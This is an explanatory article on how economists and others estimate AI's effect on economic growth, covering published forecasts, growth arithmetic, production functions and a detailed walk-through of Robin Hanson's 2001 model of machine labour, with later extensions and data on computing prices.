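# Estimating AI's effect on economic growth: numerical forecasts, econometric models and the production function

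## What is being estimated, and the two kinds of method

Economists, banks, international organisations and AI companies publish estimates of how much artificial intelligence will add to economic growth. The highest estimate is more than 400 times the lowest. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham listed fourteen forecasts from 2023 to 2025, ranging from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points of growth a year. Anton Shenk's *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published by AI Frontiers, gives almost the same range, 0.1 to 30.

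The low figures come from economists. Daron Acemoglu of MIT got the 0.07 figure by working up from the tasks AI can do. In Cunningham's list, the forecasts from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, fall between 0.15 and 1.3 points, and Goldman Sachs is at 1.5. The figure of 30 comes from GATE, a simulation model built at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress. People inside AI companies tend to give high figures. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15% a year. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) report this in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, but think 4 to 5% far more plausible for the next 10 to 15 years.

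Forecasts do not split neatly by profession, though. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh are academic economists, and one of their scenarios, which assumes full automation within twenty years, reaches growth of 18% a year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected only 3 to 5% ten years out when the economist Tyler Cowen asked him in *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. Cowen's own guess was that AI adds half a percentage point. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to whether the forecaster expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do. That explanation fits Korinek and Suh's scenario better than it fits Clark, who discussed AGI as on its way but still gave a low number because the fast-growing part of the economy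 starts small and, in his view, healthcare and physical work change slowly.

Some of the high figures also aren't predictions. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not expect growth to average 30% over the next ten years, and Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* argues against high confidence in either direction.

### Output, productivity and the baseline

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Economic growth is the yearly percentage rise in GDP, adjusted for inflation. Labour productivity is usually GDP per hour worked, as the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) defines it. Analysts at RAND, a US research organisation, treat labour productivity growth as the sum of three parts: better-skilled labour, more capital per worker ("capital deepening"), and a remainder, total factor productivity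 (TFP). TFP is the part of output that measured inputs do not explain.

Forecasters report AI's effect on different items from this list, and the number depends on which item they choose. The OECD's 2024 forecast for the United States is that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, which corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI raises productivity growth by 1.5 points a year for a decade. In their model, this makes GDP almost 30% higher by the end of the decade, or roughly 2.5 points of extra growth a year, which is the figure in Cunningham's table.

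GDP counts a new data centre as investment during construction, whether or not its AI later raises productivity. But firms record much of the cost of training models and refining data as running expenses, which GDP does not count as investment. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), GDP data can therefore both overstate AI's immediate contribution and understate its wider effect on productivity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that US data-centre investment has risen sharply, but AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far.

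Whatever the measure, AI's contribution is the difference between the path of output with AI and the path it would have taken without AI, called the baseline. Nobody observes the baseline, so a forecaster has to assume one. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company staff and other groups, found a median forecast of 2.5% yearly growth for the United States. Typical outside forecasts were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, so the gap is 0.5 or 0.8 percentage points, though the respondents may have had reasons besides AI for some of it. In September 2026, Elon Musk forecast 4% US growth in 2027 with AI and 2% without it, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026). Compared with the Federal Reserve's median projection of 2.4%, AI's contribution looks like 1.6 points instead of 2, but the Fed's projection already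 includes whatever AI effect its officials expect.

A total growth rate is easily confused with the amount AI adds to it. Clark's 3 to 5% is a total. Subtracting average US growth of about 2.2%, the figure Cowen supplied, leaves an addition of 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points. Korinek and Suh's 18% and GATE's 30% are also totals. Cunningham lists them in a column for excess growth, but at rates that high a difference of two or three points hardly matters.

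### Levels and growth rates

Moll and Imas advise anyone with a growth forecast in mind to ask first how much richer people will be in, say, 15 years, and only then to work out the yearly rate. If output reaches M times its present size after T years, the constant growth rate that gets it there is

g = M^(1/T) − 1

An economy must grow 4.7% a year to double in 15 years, and 16.6% a year to become ten times as large in the same time. The table gives the size of an economy, as a multiple of its size today, at several growth rates.

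| Growth a year | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 4.6 | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 14 | 51 | 2,600 |

Even specialists' figures need checking against this arithmetic. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that an economy growing 15% a year doubles every four and a half years. With yearly compounding, it takes almost exactly five.

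A small total gain can be converted to an approximate yearly figure by dividing it by the number of years, because compounding adds little. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7% over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year. (The bank's separate figure of 1.5 points is the yearly addition to US labour productivity growth, which compounds to 16% over a decade.) For a tenfold rise over 15 years, which is a gain of 900%, division would give 60% a year instead of 16.6%.

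A yearly figure also doesn't show what happens after the period ends. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), AI's contribution to annual productivity growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fades as adoption levels off. The paper projects that AI will make GDP 1.5% higher in 2035 than it would otherwise have been, and 3.7% higher in 2075. This is mostly a level effect, meaning that GDP ends up higher but then grows at close to its old rate, only 0.04 points faster.

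A growth effect keeps compounding, unlike a one-off gain. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek compared the two in 2023. In their baseline, productivity rises by about a third over 20 years. A one-off gain of 18%, spread over the first decade, lifts the 20-year rise to nearly 60%. If AI also speeds up innovation, adding one percentage point to the growth rate on top of that gain, productivity nearly doubles. Shenk describes a more extreme possibility, in which AI does the research that improves AI and growth climbs from 2% in the first year to 8% in the fifth and 25% in the tenth. Shenk says earlier technologies such as electricity made economies permanently richer but did not permanently raise their growth rate.

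### The production function

To connect AI with output, economists use a production function, a formula that gives an economy's output from its inputs. Robert Solow's growth model of 1956, which del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) review in *AI and jobs*, used the Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is TFP. If A = 1, α = 1/3, and there are 1,000 units of capital and 125 of labour, output is 250, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10 and 125 to the power 2/3 is 25. With 10% more capital, output rises 3.2%, to 258. With 10% more labour instead, output rises 6.6%, and with 10% higher TFP it rises 10%.

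The exponent on an input, called its product share, is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. In competitive markets, it is also the fraction of income that goes to the input's suppliers. In the example, workers receive two thirds of output, about 167 of the 250. This fraction is called the labour share.

A forecaster can enter AI as extra capital, by counting chips and data centres in K, or as higher productivity, A. Neither changes the formula. Reconfiguring the production function means changing its exponents or its form, as Robin Hanson did in 2001 by letting machines replace workers. If automation raised α from 1/3 to 0.4, a 10% increase in capital would raise output by 3.9% instead of 3.2%, and labour's share of income would fall from 67% to 60%.

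The formula also explains the gap between the OECD's two figures. When TFP rises by 1%, capital earns more, and firms invest until the capital stock has grown by the same percentage as output. Output per worker eventually rises by 1/(1−α) per cent, or 1.5% when α is 1/3. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also use a factor of about 1.5 in their 2024 forecast.

Cobb-Douglas has one awkward property: however much capital or TFP grows, the labour share stays at 1−α. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain, the formula could not account for the fall in labour shares across advanced economies since the 1980s, and economists turned to a more flexible one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

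Y = A × [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Here a is the weight on capital, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily one input replaces the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas again. With equal weights, one unit each of capital and labour produces an output of 1. Multiplying capital by ten raises output to 4.3 if σ is 2, 3.2 if σ is 1, and 1.8 if σ is 0.5. In the last case, output cannot exceed 2 however much capital is added, because labour is the bottleneck. The choice of σ therefore determines a good part of the forecast before AI is added to the model.

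### Forecasting, calibrating and estimating

To make a numerical forecast, the forecaster chooses a production function, sets its parameters, assumes a path for AI over the coming years, computes output and subtracts the baseline. In an invented example, AI capital is a separate input with a product share of 0.05 and grows 30% a year. Since 1.3 to the power 0.05 is about 1.013, AI adds about 1.3 percentage points to yearly growth. With a product share of 0.10, it adds about 2.7 points.

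Each set of assumptions is a scenario, and forecasters need not assign it a probability. Anthropic published three scenarios in September 2026, the highest with growth of 15% a year. Nolan reports that the company did not say which was most likely. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lets visitors change the inputs. It compares Acemoglu's inputs with Aghion and Bunel's, and the same formula gives productivity gains of 0.07 percentage points a year for the first and 0.68 for the second.

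An econometrician works in the opposite direction, from recorded outcomes to unknown parameters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that industries whose AI capital grew 30% a year also grew 1.3 points faster than industries with none. The product share that fits is 0.05, but this estimate has a margin of error. If the margin is plus or minus 0.08, the true share could be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.13, and AI's contribution anywhere from −0.8 to 3.5 points a year. The industries that bought AI may also be ones that would have grown faster anyway. Identification is the problem of whether the data can separate AI's effect from everything else that changed at the same time, and a larger sample does not solve it.

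Calibration sets parameters without estimating them inside the model. The modeller takes values from elsewhere or adjusts a parameter until the model reproduces a chosen fact. For example, *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) sets the parameter for how strongly AI raises TFP to 4.98, because at that value TFP rises by 0.265% over a decade. The researchers chose the 0.265% gain, a deliberately cautious figure, after reviewing other studies. Because the gain is an input to the model, its appearance in the output is not evidence for it.

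Many studies mix the methods. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) began with an experiment in which people working with AI earned 81.3% more per minute than a control group. The time a task took also fell by 8% for each year of progress in the models. The researchers extended that trend five years, which raised the 81.3% to 175%. They then replaced the 27% in Acemoglu's formula with 175% and got productivity growth of about 20% over a decade. The statistical tests apply only to the experiment, not to the assumptions that the 8% trend continues and that a gain on consulting and data-analysis tasks carries over to the rest of the affected work.

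Forecasters also borrow from one another, so the fourteen entries in Cunningham's list contain well under fourteen independent forecasts. The Bank for International Settlements took its 1.5 points partly from Goldman Sachs, and the IMF and European Central Bank forecasts on the list both use Acemoglu's framework.

The two methods often use different definitions of AI. In *A Short Review on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Lu and Zhou (2019) found that empirical studies define it narrowly, often as industrial robots, because the available data are on robots, while theorists define it broadly enough to include machines that invent things.

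A numerical forecast can describe an economy that has never existed, but the calculation does not test the assumptions behind it. An econometric estimate is based on observed data and has a stated margin of error, but it describes AI as firms used it in the years the data cover. The more AI changes the production function, the less the future will resemble those years, and the more a forecast will depend on assumptions that nobody has yet been able to check.

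## Hanson's 2001 model: machine labour in the production function

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, extends Solow's growth model by letting machines supply labour as well as capital. With parameter values that Hanson called conservative, yearly growth in world output rises from 4.3% to 45%. The model can be solved by hand, so it is easy to see which assumptions produce the increase and how much of it remains when they change.

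Hanson (1998) announced an early version of the model in a mailing list post, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. One reader asked why technology improved at rates fixed outside the model ("exogenous" growth) instead of responding to the economy ("endogenous" growth). Hanson (1998) replied a few days later that growth rates vary more easily in endogenous models, and that using one would invite the accusation that he had rigged the result.

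### Two kinds of machine

The production function is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

This is the Cobb-Douglas form again, except that M, ordinary computers, is separate from K, which is all other capital, including education and training. A stands for general technology. Ordinary computers complement workers: the more of them there are, the more an hour of work is worth. Machine intelligence replaces workers, so Hanson put it inside the labour term:

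L = H + U

H is human labour and U is labour done by machines. A unit of U does exactly what a unit of H does.

People either consume output or turn it into capital. A computer of either kind costs P, measured in units of output:

Y = C + K′ + P(M′ + U′)

C is consumption, and a prime marks the amount added per year. Hanson took as given the rates at which human population and technology grow and the price of computers falls. Software belongs in M if its price has fallen as hardware's has, and otherwise in K.

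In Hanson's numerical example, the three exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. Hanson chose diminishing returns deliberately, because if the exponents added up to one or more, growth would keep accelerating once machines supplied the labour, and there would be no steady rate to calculate.

### When machine labour starts to pay

In competitive markets, each unit of an input earns its marginal product, the output that one more unit adds. The wage is therefore Y_L = αY/L, and each unit of ordinary computers earns Y_M = γY/M.

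An investor who buys a computer today instead of a year from now gives up the interest on the money and also misses the price cut. The computer has to earn enough to cover both:

Y_M = (I − ln′P)P

I is the interest rate. ln′ denotes a growth rate, so ln′P is the rate, in percent per year, at which the price is changing at a given moment. It is negative while prices fall, so subtracting it adds to the cost of owning a computer.

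A machine worker also costs P, but it earns the wage. As long as the wage is below Y_M, investors earn more from ordinary computers, and U stays at zero. But Y_M falls with P, while the wage, αY/H in this period, rises with output per person. Once the wage reaches Y_M, investors start building machine workers, and competition between the two uses keeps Y_L and Y_M equal from then on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine that can do one worker's job costs $1 million, the worker earns $60,000 a year and the interest rate is 5%. Computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. To cover both interest and its falling price, the machine would have to earn 39.7% of its price, or $397,000 a year. That is far more than the wage, so nobody builds one. Five years later the machine costs $177,000 and has to earn $70,000 a year, while the wage has grown by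 2.8% a year to $69,000, so machine labour is about to become profitable.

If the price were going to stay at $1 million, the machine would need to earn only $50,000 a year and would be worth buying today. Buyers wait because they expect the price to fall.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) extend this logic in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. If machines that do all work can be built at any fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable, even if the machines never get cheaper or better.

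### The growth equation

Write g for the growth rate of output. In growth rates, the production function becomes

g = ln′A + α ln′L + β ln′K + γ ln′M

Investors add ordinary capital until its marginal product, βY/K, equals the interest rate. Hanson treated the interest rate as constant during steady growth, so K must grow as fast as output, giving ln′K = g. The marginal product of computers, γY/M, falls at the same rate as their price, so the number of computers grows faster than output, at the rate ln′M = g − ln′P.

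Before machine intelligence, all labour is human, so ln′L = ln′H. Substituting and solving for g gives

g = (ln′A + α ln′H − γ ln′P) / (1 − β − γ)

With machine intelligence, the wage falls in step with the price of computers too. Labour then multiplies at the same rate as computers, ln′L = g − ln′P, and

g = (ln′A − (α + γ) ln′P) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson combined the two cases in a single equation:

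g = (ln′A + α̃ ln′H − γ̃ ln′P) / (1 − β − γ̃)

Before the change, α̃ = α and γ̃ = γ. Afterwards, α̃ = 0 and γ̃ = α + γ. Labour's whole product share has moved to computers, and human population growth no longer appears in the equation.

### How the production function changes

The move from α to γ̃ is the precise sense in which machine intelligence reconfigures the production function. Once U is above zero, investors divide computers between the two uses so that a unit earns the same in each, which keeps L and M in the ratio α to γ. Putting that ratio back into the production function gives

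Y = k × A × K^β × (H + U + M)^(α+γ)

where k is a constant, 0.93 with Hanson's product shares. Human workers are now a few extra units in a pool made up mostly of machines.

When people make up 1% of the pool, adding human workers raises output less under the new function than under the old one, and adding computers raises it more. With α = 0.25 and γ = 0.02, 10% more human workers would raise output by 2.4% under the old function and 0.03% under the new one. Ten times as many ordinary computers would raise output by 4.7% under the old function, with the other inputs unchanged, while a pool ten times as large would raise it by 86% under the new one. Under the old function, an 86% rise would take about 30 trillion times as many computers.

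Hanson's large numbers come from the new exponents. With the old ones, even enormous quantities of hardware have only a small effect.

### The numerical example

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Population grows 1.5% a year, general technology improves 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, so −ln′P = 0.347. Without machine intelligence,

g = (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.0207 / 0.48 = 4.3%

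and with it,

g = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.1036 / 0.23 = 45%

World output doubles every 16 years in the first case and every 18 months in the second. The growth rates are instantaneous, so over a full year 4.3% compounds to 4.4%, and 45% to 57%.

The top of the fraction becomes five times as large because the falling price of computers now applies to 27% of production instead of 2%. The bottom, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself, roughly halves, and this doubles the fraction. Extra output funds extra capital, which produces more output, and when things that people can build have a larger exponent, less of this effect dies away in each round. Together, the changes to the top and bottom produce the tenfold rise.

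### Which assumptions matter most

Before machine intelligence, each percentage point of yearly decline in computer prices adds 0.04 percentage points to growth, so the 4.3% barely depends on the price of computers. Afterwards, each point of decline adds 1.17 points. The table repeats the calculation for slower price falls. In the last column, all three product shares are 20% higher (0.30, 0.60 and 0.024), and technology growth is lowered in each row to keep the "before" figure the same.

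| Computer prices halve every | Growth before | Growth after | Doubling time after | Growth after, shares 20% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months | 152% |
| 4 years | 3.6% | 25% | 2.8 years | 80% |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 12% | 5.6 years | 37% |
| Never | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years | 8.3% |

The top figure in the last column corresponds to a doubling time of five and a half months, in line with Hanson's "less than 6 months". The higher shares hardly change the numerator, but they cut the denominator from 0.23 to 0.076, which alone triples the growth rate. A 20% error in the product shares can therefore distort the estimated growth rate more than a factor-of-two error in computer prices.

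Hanson also considered services that customers want only from a human, perhaps for the status of having a real person serve them. If such work keeps a product share of 0.05, then α̃ is 0.05 and γ̃ is 0.22. Output then grows 31% a year and doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

In the bottom row of the table, machine labour seems to add little to growth unless computers keep getting cheaper, but this result depends on the 0.23 of diminishing returns left over after machines take labour's share. Trammell and Korinek, who followed Hanson in using a Cobb-Douglas form, treated the leftover as the share of a fixed input such as land. They set it at 5% because natural resources earn less than that today. In their version, the steady growth rate equals the rate of technology growth divided by the share of inputs that people cannot accumulate. Full automation cuts that share from 67% to 5%,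 which multiplies the growth rate by about 13 even if machine prices do not fall.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, removed the leftover entirely. In one of their models the exponents on labour and capital are 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to one, and neither technology nor hardware prices change. Growth still exceeds 30% a year if the cost of a machine that does one worker's job is below

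s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the fraction of output that people save. With a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. That is also the cost Erdil and Besiroglu estimated, from 2023 chip prices and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If the true figure is 10^16, the machine costs ten times as much, and they considered such growth unlikely at the prices of the time. Hanson's model needs falling computer prices to get fast growth, and theirs doesn't, because they disagree about diminishing returns.

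### Learning by doing

In the main model, technology improves at the same pace however fast the economy grows. Hanson also tried the simplest endogenous alternative, learning by doing. General technology improves with all the output ever produced, and computers get cheaper with all the computer use there has ever been:

A ∝ (cumulative output)^φ and P ∝ (cumulative computer use)^(−ψ)

Under steady growth, ln′A = φg and −ln′P = ψ ln′M. (The published paper has ln′Y in the second formula, a slip that does not carry over into the result.) Combining these with the earlier equations gives

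g = α̃ ln′H / (1 − β − φ − γ̃/(1 − ψ))

Hanson calibrated φ to about 0.232 and ψ to about 0.889 so that the economy starts, as before, with 4.3% growth, 1% technology growth and computer prices that halve every two years. The denominator of the fraction is then 0.087.

If machines take over a small part of labour's share, so that α̃ falls from 0.25 to 0.245, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 8. At 0.241, the denominator is down to 0.0056, growth is 64% a year and output doubles every 13 months. In the main model, the same change would only shorten the doubling time to 14 years. At 0.24, the denominator becomes negative and growth accelerates continually, with no steady rate.

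Faster growth produces more experience, which makes computers cheaper, which speeds up growth again. The model does produce this feedback, but its doubling time of 13 months is not reliable. Reproducing that figure requires φ and ψ to more decimal places than Hanson printed, and the published values of 0.23 and 0.89 give 14.6 months. The calibration also attributes all past technical progress to experience and none to research or luck.

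### Falling wages and rising capital income

Before machine intelligence, wages in Hanson's example rise 2.8% a year, which is the growth rate of output minus that of population. Afterwards, they fall with the price of computers, halving every two years. If the interest rate did not change, the $70,000 wage at which machine labour became profitable in the earlier example would fall to $35,000 after two years and about $2,200 after ten.

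Total output grows rapidly, but the number of machine workers grows faster, by 80% a year, and doubles every ten months. Output per worker, counting both people and machines, therefore falls. Hanson compared this with Malthus's account of population, in which numbers grow until each person has little, and noted that wages could fall below what a person needs to live on.

Human incomes can still rise if people own the machines. If two households each earn $60,000 a year in wages and one also receives $20,000 a year from capital, then after four years at Hanson's rates, each household's wages fall to $15,000. That is the entire income of the household without capital. The other household's capital income grows with world output to about $121,000, provided it has reinvested enough to keep its share of the world's capital.

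Growth and wages do not depend on whether the machines are property or keep their own earnings, as Hanson (1998) wrote on the mailing list. In either case, an investor who pays for a machine worker expects repayment out of its wages. But ownership determines how much of the income goes to people.

In some versions of the model, wages rise. If customers insist on human service for 5% of production, wages equal 0.05 × Y/H and grow with output per person, by almost 30% a year. They would first drop, because labour's share falls from 25% to 5%. If the share fell all at once, wages would take about five and a half years to recover.

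Hanson's prediction about wages also depends on machines being perfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek worked out the case in which machines are close but imperfect substitutes, land is fixed and all technical progress makes capital more productive. Wages then rise in the long run if the substitution parameter ρ is smaller than the combined exponent on capital and labour. With land's share at 5%, that exponent is 0.95, so wages rise even with very close substitutes, as long as the elasticity of substitution is below 20. Hanson's prediction about growth is much less sensitive to changes of this kind.

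### What the model leaves out

Hanson assumed that investors can build any amount of capital instantly and that it never wears out. Both assumptions make the shift to machine labour come too early. If computers lose 20% of their usefulness each year, a machine worker has to earn an extra 20% of its price each year, and in the $1 million example machine labour starts about a year later. The steady growth rate afterwards is still 45%, because wear raises the required return without changing how fast it falls. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, depreciation of about 30% a year roughly doubles the saving rate needed for explosive growth, from 20% to 40%, while delays of a few years between investment and use lower the growth rate only slightly.

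The model also needs a great deal of saving, and its only limit on saving is total output. Hanson's example of investors who satisfy the constant-interest assumption is people with logarithmic utility, for whom the interest rate equals their own impatience plus the growth rate. If impatience is 2% a year, the interest rate rises from about 6% to 47%. The spending equation then requires investment, which here includes education and training, to rise from 36% of output to 74%. A society that saved less would grow more slowly than 45% a year. The higher interest rate would also delay the switch by about two years in the $1 million example.

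Hanson's model also leaves out new kinds of jobs. If people invent work that only people can do, they keep some of labour's share, as in the 27-month case, so growth is slower and wages hold up better. Trammell and Korinek doubted that this could last, because human abilities are finite and machines that have all of them could do the new jobs too.

In Hanson's simplest version, machines become able to do every human job at once, though in a second version in the same paper they take on jobs one by one. The model also assumes that the price of all machine labour falls like that of computers. But much human work needs a body, and Erdil and Besiroglu, who left robots out of their own cost estimate, mention a price of about $100,000 for an advanced industrial robot. If motors and joints get cheaper more slowly than chips, the model overstates growth.

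Other omissions work in the opposite direction. In the model, technology improves at the same rate whether the economy doubles every 18 months or every 16 years, even though machines could presumably do research. Hanson also assumed strong diminishing returns, where growth theorists often prefer constant or increasing ones. For these two reasons, he thought the paper probably underestimated the effect. The table and the learning-by-doing variant suggest that these two assumptions could matter far more than the omission of depreciation or building delays. Of the omissions that could make the estimate too high, only saving might matter as much.

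### Computing prices since 2001

Hanson assumed that the price of computing halves every two years, which gives buyers 41% more computing per dollar each year. For AI chips, this has been very accurate. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted trends to Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that calculations per dollar at 16-bit precision, a format common in AI, rose 40.8% a year. Epoch AI weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it and found a rise of 49% a year after inflation from 2023 to the end of 2025, or a doubling every 1.7 years (with a margin of error from 1.4 to 2.3 years). The rise was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then much faster as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over.

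Other measures give very different rates. The right-hand column below puts each one into Hanson's equation with the original product shares.

| Measure | Price halves (or performance per dollar doubles) every | Growth with machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, AI chips, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 52% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit calculations | 2.0 years | 45% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit calculations | 2.5 years | 36% |
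| Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory size | 8 years | 14% |
| US consumer price index for computers | 12 years | 11% |

The last row comes from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026), where the index for computers, peripherals and smart home assistants fell from 100 in December 2007 to 34.8 in January 2026. This index covers household goods and is not adjusted for general inflation. Because P measures the price of computers relative to other prices, it fell somewhat faster than the table shows.

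Memory is the more serious problem, because an AI system needs both memory and calculation. Suppose that each initially accounts for half of a machine's cost and that the machine always needs them in the same proportion. After eight years, the price of calculation has fallen to a sixteenth of its original level, but the price of memory has fallen only to half. The whole machine then costs 28% of its original price, equivalent to a halving every 4.4 years. At that rate, Hanson's equation gives growth of about 23%.

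The cost of a machine worker depends on software as well as hardware, since better software does the same work with less computing. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025, and found that it fell by a factor of five to ten each year. This cost is closer to the price of machine labour than any chip price is, and it fell many times faster than Hanson assumed.

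Putting that rate into the equation would be a mistake, however. Even the lower figure, a fivefold fall each year, gives growth of 9.6% a year before machine intelligence. That is far above the world economy's current growth, so a price decline that steep cannot yet apply to 2% of production. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models are larger and do more computing per question. If employers need the best available model to replace a worker, the price they face may not be falling.

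Hanson's model also assumes that computer prices fall at the same rate regardless of demand, but in 2026 prices rose. Rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip had risen 40% by the spring as demand for AI services outran supply, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In August, *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that servers with Nvidia's AI chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027 because of the price of memory. By November, some server makers were adding up to 45% to prices they had already agreed with customers, according to *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026). The memory shortage also affected household computers, whose prices were rising year on year for only the second time in 15 years, according to Counterpoint Research's analysis of the consumer price index.

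The shortage may not last. Late in 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and a few quarters of rising prices are weak evidence against a trend that has held for nearly twenty years. But prices rose while machines did only a small part of the world's work. In Hanson's example the stock of computers has to grow by 80% a year. If chip and memory factories could not expand that fast, prices would stop falling just when growth depended most on their falling. If prices did not fall and Hanson's other numbers stayed the same, the 45% would become 4.3%.

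## How tasks combine: gradual automation and bottlenecks

In Hanson's simplest model, machines become able to do every human job at once. Real automation is gradual, and while people still do some of the work, output depends on how their work combines with the machines' work. How a model combines the two affects its long-run forecast more than any other modelling choice.

### Hanson's continuum of jobs

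In the second model of the 2001 paper, Hanson lined up all jobs from 0 to 1 in order of people's advantage over computers. In the job at position θ, one person does the work of a(θ) computers, and a(θ) rises along the line. Output is

ln Y = ln A + β ln K + λ ∫₀¹ ln f(θ) dθ, with f(θ) = a(θ)h(θ) + m(θ)

Here f(θ) is the amount of work done in job θ, h and m are the people and computers assigned to it, and λ is the product share of all jobs together. M now includes every computer, whether its job is routine or needs intelligence.

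Employers use computers where people's advantage is smallest. Computers therefore do every job up to a border b, and people do the rest. Competition spreads computers evenly over their jobs, M/b in each, and people evenly over theirs, H/(1−b) in each. At the border an employer is indifferent between the two, so M/b computers must do as much work as H/(1−b) people who are each worth a(b) computers:

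M/H = a(b) × b/(1−b)

Hanson used this formula to estimate how fast computers could go from doing 25% of jobs to 75%, if people's advantage is three times as large at the 75% mark as at the 25% mark. The fraction b/(1−b) rises ninefold, from 1/3 to 3, and a(b) triples, so the number of computers per person has to rise 27-fold. Hanson calculated that this would take four years, assuming that computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year.

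The 27-fold rise comes from three terms. Computers earn λb of total output, so

M/H = λ × b × (Y/H) / Y_M

With a constant interest rate, the amount each computer must earn, Y_M, falls in proportion to its price, to a quarter of its initial value in four years. That alone multiplies the number of computers by 4. The border b also triples and output per person rises 2.25-fold, so the number of computers grows 27-fold in total.

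The tripling of b appears in both formulas for M/H, so it cancels. Cheaper computers and higher output per person must together supply a factor of nine. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew only 2.8% a year, as it does in Hanson's example before machine intelligence, this would take just under six years. It would take about 23 years if prices halved only every ten years, and about 15 if they halved every two years but people's advantage were 100 times as large at the 75% mark.

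The growth equation has almost the same form as in the simplest model:

g = (ln′A + α ln′H − γ ln′P + λb′) / (1 − β − γ), with α = λ(1−b) and γ = λb

Labour's product share now moves to computers gradually, and the new term λb′ adds to growth while the border is moving. (The published equation also subtracts a term for the rise in a(b). That term does not follow from the production function, in which output growth is the growth of A plus the growth of each input times its product share.)

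With λ at 0.27 and Hanson's other numbers, growth without the λb′ term is 8% a year when computers do a quarter of jobs, 16% when they do half, 27% when they do three quarters and 45% when they do all of them. If computers take over an eighth of all jobs each year, as in the four-year example, the λb′ term adds about 9 points to growth when they do half. The total is then 25%, or about 24% per person, so the 22% that Hanson assumed is close to the model's own result.

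Wages can fall even as output grows. A person earns a(b) times what a computer earns. In the four-year example, a(b) triples but a computer's earnings fall to a quarter of their initial level, so wages fall by 25% while output per person more than doubles. Wages rise only if the border moves into jobs where people's advantage grows faster than computer prices fall.

In a third model, Hanson separated hardware from software. Each job takes either labour and education or hardware and software, and only hardware gets cheaper quickly. Hanson assumed that a job depends on software when a machine does it as much as it depends on education when a person does it. Software then takes over education's share of product, and hardware takes over raw labour's share. Education was already part of K in the first model, so growth stays at 45%. But if half of the 0.27 went to software that got cheaper no faster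 than ordinary capital, growth would be 25%.

### A fixed share for every task

Both models add up the logarithms of the work done in each job, which makes them Cobb-Douglas across jobs, with an elasticity of substitution of one. Each job therefore keeps the same share of spending however cheap its work becomes. Joseph Zeira also makes this strong assumption in his 1998 model of automation.

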